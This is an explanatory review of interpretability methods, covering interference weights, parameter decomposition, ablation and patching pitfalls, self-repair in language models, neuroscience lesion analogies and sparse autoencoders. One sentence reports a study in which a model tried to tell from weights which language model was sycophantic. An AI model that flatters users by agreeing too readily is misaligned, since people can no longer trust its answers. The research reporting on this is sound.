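The finding probably isn't limited to InceptionV1, because *Curve Detectors*, from the same project, reports such units in every vision model its team explored in detail. But the set of ten was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes additional detectors that fill gaps among the known ones but aren't visible in single units. The researchers found them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into more specific features. The earlier team had access to every weight in the network but missed these detectors because it looked for one detector per unit.

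### Weights that come from crowding

Weights are also harder to read when features don't line up with single units. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose a network has to pass five features through a layer with only two dimensions. The tidiest arrangement represents each feature as an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 72 degrees apart in a circle. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two places apart.

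The network only has to copy each feature from input to output. Ideally, every feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the rest. The actual calculation is

output = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

where *x* lists the five features, *W* compresses them into two dimensions, and its transpose *Wᵀ* expands them again. The product *WᵀW* contains the effective weights between features, and these equal the overlaps. With a bias *b* of −0.31 for each feature, switching on feature 1 alone gives 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, which is a reasonable copy. Switching on features 1 and 3 together gives 0 for both of them and 0.31 for feature 2, which was off. The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together.

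The weight of 0.31 between features 1 and 2 is a side effect of squeezing five features into two dimensions, but a researcher who found it might conclude that the network treats one feature as evidence for the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such values interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained pairs of small networks on the same task from different random starting points and found that only the useful weights agreed within each pair. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. They describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it.

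*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) gives a clear example from a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model could complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". It stores no direct connection between those two tokens, because all signals pass through a shared vector of 256 numbers. But multiplying the matrices along the way gives the net effect of "IN" on "E", which the paper calls a virtual weight. The largest virtual weight in the direct path from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

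Another case shows that weights can mislead even when each is read correctly. One feature in the model is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code. It responds to signs of code earlier in the text, and negative weights on spaces keep it from responding to spaces as it does to line breaks. Its largest positive inputs, however, come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it depends on where a token appears. Position also reaches the feature through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens, and this second input almost exactly offsets the first, so together they act as a constant.

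Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight changed the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens, to separate useful weights from interference. By this measure, "E" rose to second place among the tokens linked to "IN", and "utions" fell to around a thousandth of the top tokens' effect. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect barely harmed the model, but too many remained for anyone to read. Writing out every virtual weight had expanded the model to about 331 million numbers, and nearly half of those sampled helped at least slightly. Turner and colleagues suspect they divided the model into the wrong parts, and that better ones would leave fewer connections to explain.

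These measurements also depend on the choice of inputs. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has a fixed value, but the evidence that it does nothing useful came from text, and it might matter on text unlike the training data.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better parts in the weights themselves. It rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, looking for pieces that each do one job. Take a layer with inputs *a* and *b* whose outputs are 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*. One way to split it is:

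- a piece that adds 2*a* + 2*b* to both outputs, and so responds to the sum of the inputs
- a piece that adds *a* − *b* to one output and *b* − *a* to the other, and so responds to their difference

A matrix with two inputs can be split into a piece that responds to their sum and a piece that responds to their difference. If the inputs are always either equal or opposite, only one of these pieces is active at a time. Splitting the matrix by output would leave both pieces active every time. Parameter decomposition therefore splits it by sum and difference. With other inputs, it might split the same weights differently.

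Two methods from 2025 established the approach on small problems. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition used pieces that each took as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing random combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) made the test stricter. Its method trains a helper network to estimate which pieces the model needs for each token. It then searches for the most damaging way to remove the rest, wholly or partly, and adjusts the pieces to preserve the output.

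The harsher test helps detect pieces that cancel each other out, as the two position inputs nearly did in the line-break feature. Both pieces might seem unnecessary in a simple test because removing them together would change nothing, but removing only one would change the result.

The method split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average token needed 205. Giving the method up to four times as many pieces did not increase the number in use. This suggests that the number reflects something about the model, but it doesn't prove that the pieces are the right ones.

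Some pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because it interacts with other pieces that respond to those words. Another directs attention to the most recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced that attention, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. Its weights were spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that researchers had usually studied one at a time. The team also edited the model's handling of emoticons by hand, and the edits had predictable effects.

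The account is still rough. When the researchers kept only the pieces the helper network marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. The output held up against a limited search for damaging removals, but a search eight times as long broke it completely. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable. Their model is tiny by commercial standards, so the result shows that the method can work on a real language model, but not that it would work on a large one.

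### Giving the weights to a language model

Some researchers now give a network's weights to a language model and ask it to explain them. Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried something similar with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each and gave Claude all the weights as text. Claude could not run the networks or use any tools.

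Claude did well with local arithmetic. It correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it found a pattern in the last layer's weights that separated the four vehicle outputs from the six animal outputs. But it also said that networks trained on pictures of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10, and it mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one that recognised animals.

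Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs correctly, but it misnamed all four because it had assumed the usual CIFAR-10 order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer's arrays, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these results come from single runs of one model, and Ahmed did not repeat Takehi and colleagues' experiments, so he doesn't claim to refute them.

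The reordering test shows why a correct name is weak evidence of understanding the weights. The numbers showed that four outputs belonged together, but they did not contain the label "airplane". The curve researchers got their labels from pictures, and Claude supplied its labels from memory. According to Ahmed, Takehi and colleagues met a similar limit when GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its users. It could tell once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which exist only while a model is processing an input.

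## Intervening on parts of the network

Researchers use recordings and weights to form hypotheses about what a part of a network does. They test a hypothesis by changing that part and seeing what happens to the output.

To measure the effect of an activation patch, researchers run the network on a prompt without changes as a baseline, run it again with one activation replaced by a value saved from another prompt, and compare the two outputs.

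The direction in which an activation is copied determines what the experiment tests. Suppose a model answers one prompt correctly and fails on a slightly altered version. Copying an activation from the failed run into the successful one tests whether that part of the network is necessary for the right answer, while copying from the successful run into the failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that offers both tests, and suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair of prompts exists.

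### What precision removes

Neuroscientists who silence a brain region risk missing part of it or affecting its neighbours. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains that affecting the neighbours can make the region look more important than it is, while missing part of the region can make it look less important, because the remaining part may sustain the behaviour. In a network, a researcher can overwrite the output of one attention head without changing the other heads in the layer.

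Damage to a brain can also spread after the initial lesion. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) destroyed the primary visual cortex, V1, in seven mice. The mice became worse at detecting faint patterns, then partly recovered over the following week. But they had lost many neurons in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, so the lasting deficit might have come from there. The researchers also had to lesion a touch area in other mice to check that surgery alone did not explain the result. In a network, a researcher can undo an ablation by running the original model file.

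A network can be run twice from exactly the same state, which is never quite possible with an animal. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) examines a network that predicts the redshifts of galaxies, which indicate their distance. As a check, the researchers patched one head's own output back into it for 320 galaxies and got exactly the original predictions. If patching in a different value changes a prediction, the change must therefore come from that value.

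### Choosing what to put in a part's place

A researcher who removes a part has to replace its activation with some value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a network's activations. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

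Suppose a unit *h* is 6 when a sentence is a statement and 4 when it is a question, and the network's output is max(0, 5 − h). The output is normally 0 for statements and 1 for questions. If half the sentences are questions, the mean of *h* is 5. Here is what each replacement does to a statement:

| Replacement | Value of *h* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
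| Resampled from a question | 4 | 1 |
| Resampled from another statement | 6 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes *h* look extremely important for statements, mean ablation makes it look irrelevant, and resampling can do either. No sentence sets *h* to 0, so the network never outputs 5 on its own. No sentence sets *h* to its mean of 5 either, although that value happens to be harmless here. Resampling uses values that *h* really takes, but it can still create an impossible combination, in which one part of the network represents a question and the rest represents a statement.

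The astronomy researchers switched from zero ablation to patching for this reason. They paired galaxies that had nearly the same redshift but very different values of another measured property, forming 1,583 pairs, then replaced the head's output for the first galaxy in each pair with its output for the second. The prediction changed by 0.0009 on average, while the two galaxies' predictions typically differed by 0.035. The head therefore seems to explain little of that difference, although larger shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

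The result of resampling can depend on how the replacement values are chosen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three rules for resampling the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the language model GPT-2. The first rule draws from all of a feature's recorded activations, including zeros, so it can switch a feature on in text where it was off. Under this rule, a score based on the 50 top-ranked features was 4%. The second rule leaves zeros alone and resamples only positive values, which raised the score to 83%. The third rule also draws those values from similar positions in the text, which raised it to 87%.

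The choice of replacement value sometimes hardly matters. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged weights rather than activations, and found nearly the same results whether the damaged weights were set to zero or to the average weight of the whole matrix. The averages were tiny compared with the weights they replaced, so the two interventions were almost the same.

The researcher also has to choose how to measure the effect. Language models give each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then convert the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and an ablation reduces the gap between their logits by 1. The probability of the initially favoured token falls from 99.3% to 98.2% if the gap was 5, but from 62% to 38% if it was 0.5.

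*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes ACDC, an automatic search that discards any connection whose patching changes the chosen measure by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, ACDC would discard the connection in the first case and keep it in the second, although the logits change by the same amount in both.

### When either of two units is enough

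Some parts are hard to find with any replacement value. Take a network with an input *x* of 0 or 1 and two hidden units that both copy it:

a = x

b = x

y = min(1, a + b)

When *x* is 1, both units are 1 and the output is 1. Ablating *a* or *b* alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

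Patching gives a different result. Copying *a* = 1 into a run where *x* is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does copying *b* = 1. Either unit is enough to produce the output, so neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that a part's effect under patching generally doesn't determine or even bound its effect under ablation. The two tests can therefore disagree because of redundancy rather than a mistake.

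Primate brains have a similar arrangement for rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions and reversible silencing, both the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. Losing only one of these areas causes a temporary deficit, but losing both causes a lasting one.

The obvious remedy is to ablate parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts in each. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. A computer can test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of heads for a single behaviour. But there are more than nine million billion possible sets of eleven heads, and researchers have already found a group of that size in this model.

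### Self-repair in language models

That group helps GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's, and that ablating all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

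Backups are harder to find than the duplicate units in the example above, because they may do nothing until another part fails. To turn unit *b* into a backup, change the network to:

b = max(0, x − a)

y = a + b

Now *b* is 0 on every input while *a* is working. Ablating *a* makes *b* equal to *x*, so the output doesn't change. Even a complete record of the intact network's activity wouldn't distinguish *b* from a unit that never does anything, although in this small case the weights would show the difference.

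In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. When they did this to middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the correct token would otherwise have lost. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of that layer's own contribution explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response.

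Part of this came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from layers that normally lower the leading token's score but now lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the second mechanism with a part that adds *x* to a score and a later part that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the first part also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*. No other part has taken over the first part's function, even though the small drop looks like repair.

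Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair of single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

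Some of the repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before a language model calculates its final logits, it divides the combined output of its layers by a number *S* that reflects the output's overall size. Removing a head often shrinks the combined output, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S′*, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it to respond, the result is

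change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so 0.19 of the lost 0.5 is recovered even though no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

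The replacement value also affects these results. For one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda, who first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, now warn that many cases may be uninteresting consequences of forcing a model into states that no input produces. They recommend either holding the division step fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

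They also think circuit searches can still work despite partial repair, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when repair hides some of their effect. The search is more likely to wrongly include or exclude borderline parts. The problem can be severe on a narrow task, as when ablating the three name-copying heads together left almost 90% of the original lead in place.

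Gong and colleagues offer a way to find backups without trying every combination. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. If one picks a known backup and another head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also held the heads that their method found at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the loss of the main three. The lead fell sharply, which is good evidence that these heads carry out the repair.

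The method still needs a researcher to supply the first set of heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at identifying the backups. The list of eight backups came from earlier work that tracked how heads changed after the main three were removed, so a high score partly reflects agreement between similar methods. But circuits completed this way also beat randomly completed ones in eight other models, so the approach is not limited to GPT-2.

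### When silencing and lesions disagree

A trained network's weights stay fixed during these experiments, so it compensates for damage only within a single run. Brains also adjust over hours and days, so the timing of an experiment can change its result.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a small area of the zebra finch brain that sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the birds' song. Finches with Nif destroyed sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. But when the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs broke down into something like the babbling of young finches, typically within 20 minutes. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not cause the breakdown.

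To explain the difference, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, HVC's activity dropped at once, recovered over the following hours, and returned to its usual pattern during song within days. The birds did not need to relearn the song. HVC had apparently depended on steady excitation from Nif and adjusted when it stopped.

The team saw the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing motor cortex ruined their performance. The team later permanently lesioned the region in one of these rats, and when tested ten days afterwards, it performed the task as before.

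Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Silencing Nif was a precise intervention with a large, repeatable effect, but it would have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the song needed information from Nif. "The sharper it is, the more careful you have to be," Bence Ölveczky, the study's senior author, said of tools for such interventions in Reardon's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015).

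Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found a case closer to the two redundant units. They silenced part of the premotor cortex in mice waiting to make a planned movement. When they silenced only one side of the brain, the activity there soon returned to the pattern for that movement. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the waiting period ended, as Hu and colleagues explain. Either side could apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown whether the other side restored the plan or each side maintained it independently.

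Quintana and colleagues used reversible silencing to tell permissive and instructive areas apart. In 13 mice, they first silenced V1 with light on a third of the trials, and the mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns. They then kept the light on for whole sessions, and the mice largely recovered by the first full day. When they returned to occasional silencing, the deficit came back. If other areas had adjusted to the loss of V1's background activity, occasional silencing should no longer have mattered. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and that the mice switch to another route when it is unavailable. The light reduced V1's activity by only roughly 80%, so the remaining activity may have helped the mice recover.

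Interpretability researchers can often make a similar distinction in seconds. Suppose a unit *s* carries a signal of 0 or 1, a unit *t* is always 5, and the output is max(0, s + t − 5). Setting *t* to zero abolishes the output, just as silencing Nif abolished normal song. Setting *t* to its mean changes nothing. Together, these results show that the output depends on *t*'s constant level but that *t* carries no information.

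### Causal relevance and causal role

We can know that a part supplies information without knowing what the part does with it. If ablating a head cuts the lead of "Mary" over "John" by 1 logit, the head may have raised the score for "Mary", lowered the score for "John", or only supplied the information that a later head uses to select which name to copy.

Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Jonas and Kording's lesions showed that certain transistors were causally relevant, but not what role they played. To separate the three roles of the head, a researcher can measure the two names' scores individually, then repeat the ablation while holding the later heads at their normal outputs. If the lead no longer changes, the head works through those later heads.

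### Patching one direction

Because features often don't correspond to single units, researchers also patch a single direction in a layer's activation space, or a small set of directions called a subspace, and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that this can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that carries the feature.

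Consider a feature *f* that is 0 or 1, and a layer with two units, *p* and *q*. Unit *p* equals *f*, but no later part reads it. Unit *q* affects the output but is always 0. The feature actually reaches the output through a third unit, *r*, outside the layer:

p = f

q = 0

r = f

y = r + 2q

Suppose a researcher patches a run where *f* is 0 with activations from a run where *f* is 1. Patching *p* alone has no effect on the output because no later part of the network reads it, and patching *q* alone has no effect because *q* is 0 in both runs. Patching the whole layer therefore has no effect either. But patching only the diagonal direction, halfway between *p* and *q*, does change the output. The saved activation is (1, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). After the patch *q* is 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as if the feature had been on. This makes the layer seem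 to represent the feature in a form that the network uses, although the layer plays no part in the behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most people would accept can also meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

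The example supports a limited version of the warning. If patching one direction changes the output and patching the whole layer doesn't, the one-direction patch may have created a state that no input produces, such as (0.5, 0.5) here. But a whole-layer patch can also leave the output unchanged because two real effects within the layer cancel out. The comparison is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't conclusive by itself.

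### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have also used patching to look for where a model stores a fact. In causal tracing, they add noise to the model's representation of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise and see which ones bring the answer back. If restoring activations in a middle layer works best, that layer seems the natural place to edit the fact.

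Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where tracing located a fact did not predict which layers were best to edit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites this result and one by Makelov and colleagues as evidence that a successful intervention may not mean what it seems to.

Tracing identifies activations that can carry the answer to the output, while editing requires a place where changing the weights can override that answer. An edit to a late layer can make a model answer "Rome" without changing the place where it looked up "Paris". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the fact, and a failed edit in the layer that tracing identified doesn't show that the tracing was wrong.

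## Choosing the units of description

Before researchers can ablate or patch part of a network, they have to decide what counts as a part. A full recording gives the value of every unit, but units are only one way of dividing up the activity. A different set of units can carry out exactly the same calculation.

### One calculation, two sets of units

Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 1, and the next step reads them with weights of 2 and 0:

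(3, 1) · (2, 0) = 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6

The first unit supplies the whole output. Now turn both the activation and the weights 45 degrees anticlockwise. The activation becomes (1.41, 2.83) and the weights become (1.41, 1.41):

1.41 × 1.41 + 2.83 × 1.41 = 2 + 4 = 6

Every coordinate has changed, but the output is still 6, and the two versions would also give the same output for any other activation. The first unit now contributes 2 and the second contributes 4. A researcher who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that the second unit is irrelevant in the original network but more important than the first in the turned one. Both measurements would be correct, and no further recording could show which pair of units is the real one.

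The rotation makes no difference here because the next step is a weighted sum, but many steps in a network are not weighted sums. For example, a layer that sets each unit's value to zero if it is negative changes (3, −1) to (3, 0). If (3, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.83, 1.41). Both values are positive, so the layer doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The rotation has changed what the network computes, so the original axes matter.

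In a language model, the axes matter inside the feed-forward layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. They matter much less in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers read and write it mostly through weighted sums, so there is little mathematical reason to treat its 500th number as meaningful on its own.

### Single neurons

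Neuroscientists faced the same choice earlier. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares the search for meaningful units in networks with the old hypothesis of "gnostic cells", neurons that fire only for one specific concept, such as a person's grandmother. Single units are convenient because each has a fixed place in the network and researchers can ablate it. Some have understandable functions, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

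Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the same of attention heads. It also describes whole layers as too coarse to be natural parts. Large models have millions of units, and Davies and Khakzar know of no accepted way to decide which ones to study.

Single units were the wrong choice if the information remains after the relevant units are removed. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from prefrontal cortex in which task details were still readable from the population after the experimenters excluded every neuron that was selective on its own. They also cite work on artificial networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

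### Directions chosen in advance

A direction can capture a feature that is spread over many units. Researchers often look for such a direction with a linear probe, a classifier that learns to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. For "The cat meows for dinner", a part-of-speech probe should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. Rotating the axes doesn't change what a probe can predict, because rotating its weights in the same way gives the same weighted sum.

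A probe finds only what researchers look for, and it may find information that the network never uses. According to Hu and colleagues, an object's category can be decoded from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. Researchers can identify a direction that encodes unused information when a probe reads it accurately but removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

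More flexible probes can detect properties that no weighted sum of activations would reveal, but they may compute those properties themselves rather than read them from the network. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of a language model trained to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model is in effect a probe, but its captions are as much evidence about the language model as about the image network.

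Other methods find directions without labels. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the directions in which activations vary most, but it can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions. For the earlier example of five features squeezed into two dimensions, it would return two.

### Learning a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to solve both problems, since they need no labels and can return far more directions than dimensions. An SAE takes an activation *h*, which is a list of numbers, and computes

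z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of *W_dec* is a dictionary entry, a direction in the layer's activation space. The list *z* says how strongly each entry is active, and the function σ keeps those strengths from being negative. The result *ĥ* is the SAE's attempt to rebuild *h* from the active entries. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

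loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the strengths, so a larger λ pushes training towards using fewer entries. A popular variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest entries for each activation.

In the earlier example, where the activation is (3, 1), the first axis could stand for "blue" and the second for "square". A dictionary with one entry along each axis rebuilds the activation perfectly with strengths of 3 and 1, at a penalty of 4λ. A third entry of length 1 that points along (3, 1) rebuilds it equally well with a single strength of 3.16, at a penalty of 3.16λ. Training can therefore lower the penalty by adding a "blue square" entry, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

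*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six entries, two of them active at a time. A larger one can have nine entries, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but does not represent colour and shape separately. In the limit, a dictionary with one entry for every activation in the training data would be perfectly sparse but explain nothing.

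### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE doesn't rebuild activations perfectly. Researchers usually report the explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the activations' total variance. A more demanding test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that GPT-4, when run with activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on general text cut performance by 40%, and those trained on text for one task cut it by 10%.

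Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 entries to 98,304. The error fell from 2.72 with the smallest to 1.21 with the second largest, and doubling the size once more reduced it only to 1.14. A weighted sum of the original activation predicts much of the error's size and direction, so an explanation built only from dictionary entries omits something systematic about the model, not just noise.

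### Different seeds and sizes

If a layer had one correct list of features, SAEs trained from different random seeds should find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 entries, using the same text in the same order. They matched entries between the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Only 42% of entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared.

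A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, so the 45-degree turn in the first example would count as no change. But the test is stricter than this suggests, because two unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these entries had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So even an entry with a clear meaning may not appear in another training run.

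Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes to test whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. To test completeness, they moved entries from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768. Some of these entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked the information they carried. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the smaller dictionary resembled it.

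A second SAE was trained on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries to test whether those entries divide further. This "meta-SAE" expressed an entry for Albert Einstein as a combination of scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given the meta-SAE's description of an entry and asked to pick that entry from five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

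This is good evidence that many entries are mixtures, but it doesn't show that the smaller pieces are the true units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. An "Einstein" entry may also have a unique part that the network uses to recall facts specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE has the same kind of objective as the first SAE, so its pieces could be mixtures too.

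### Stable subspaces

When an entry fails to reappear, the second dictionary may have missed the information or divided it differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of entries were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differed.

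Removing stable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Different unstable entries appeared in each run, but together they covered much the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. Any direction in a plane can be built from two others, so each run can produce different directions that still describe the plane.

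A subspace can thus be a sound unit when its individual directions are not, but it may also be too coarse. The unstable entries had an effective dimensionality around 60% of the layer's, so treating them as one unit would combine much unrelated material. If patching a subspace changes several behaviours that should be independent, it probably contains more than one thing. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't prove that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

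Training for longer didn't remove the instability, which levelled off at about 8% of entries after 10 billion tokens. The standard SAE, which uses a sparsity penalty, had almost no unstable entries, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

Stable entries could still be wrong, since every run might make the same mistake. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on simulated activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of SAE, BatchTopK, explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other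 types recovered 7 to 9%, even though all four explained 71% of the variance.

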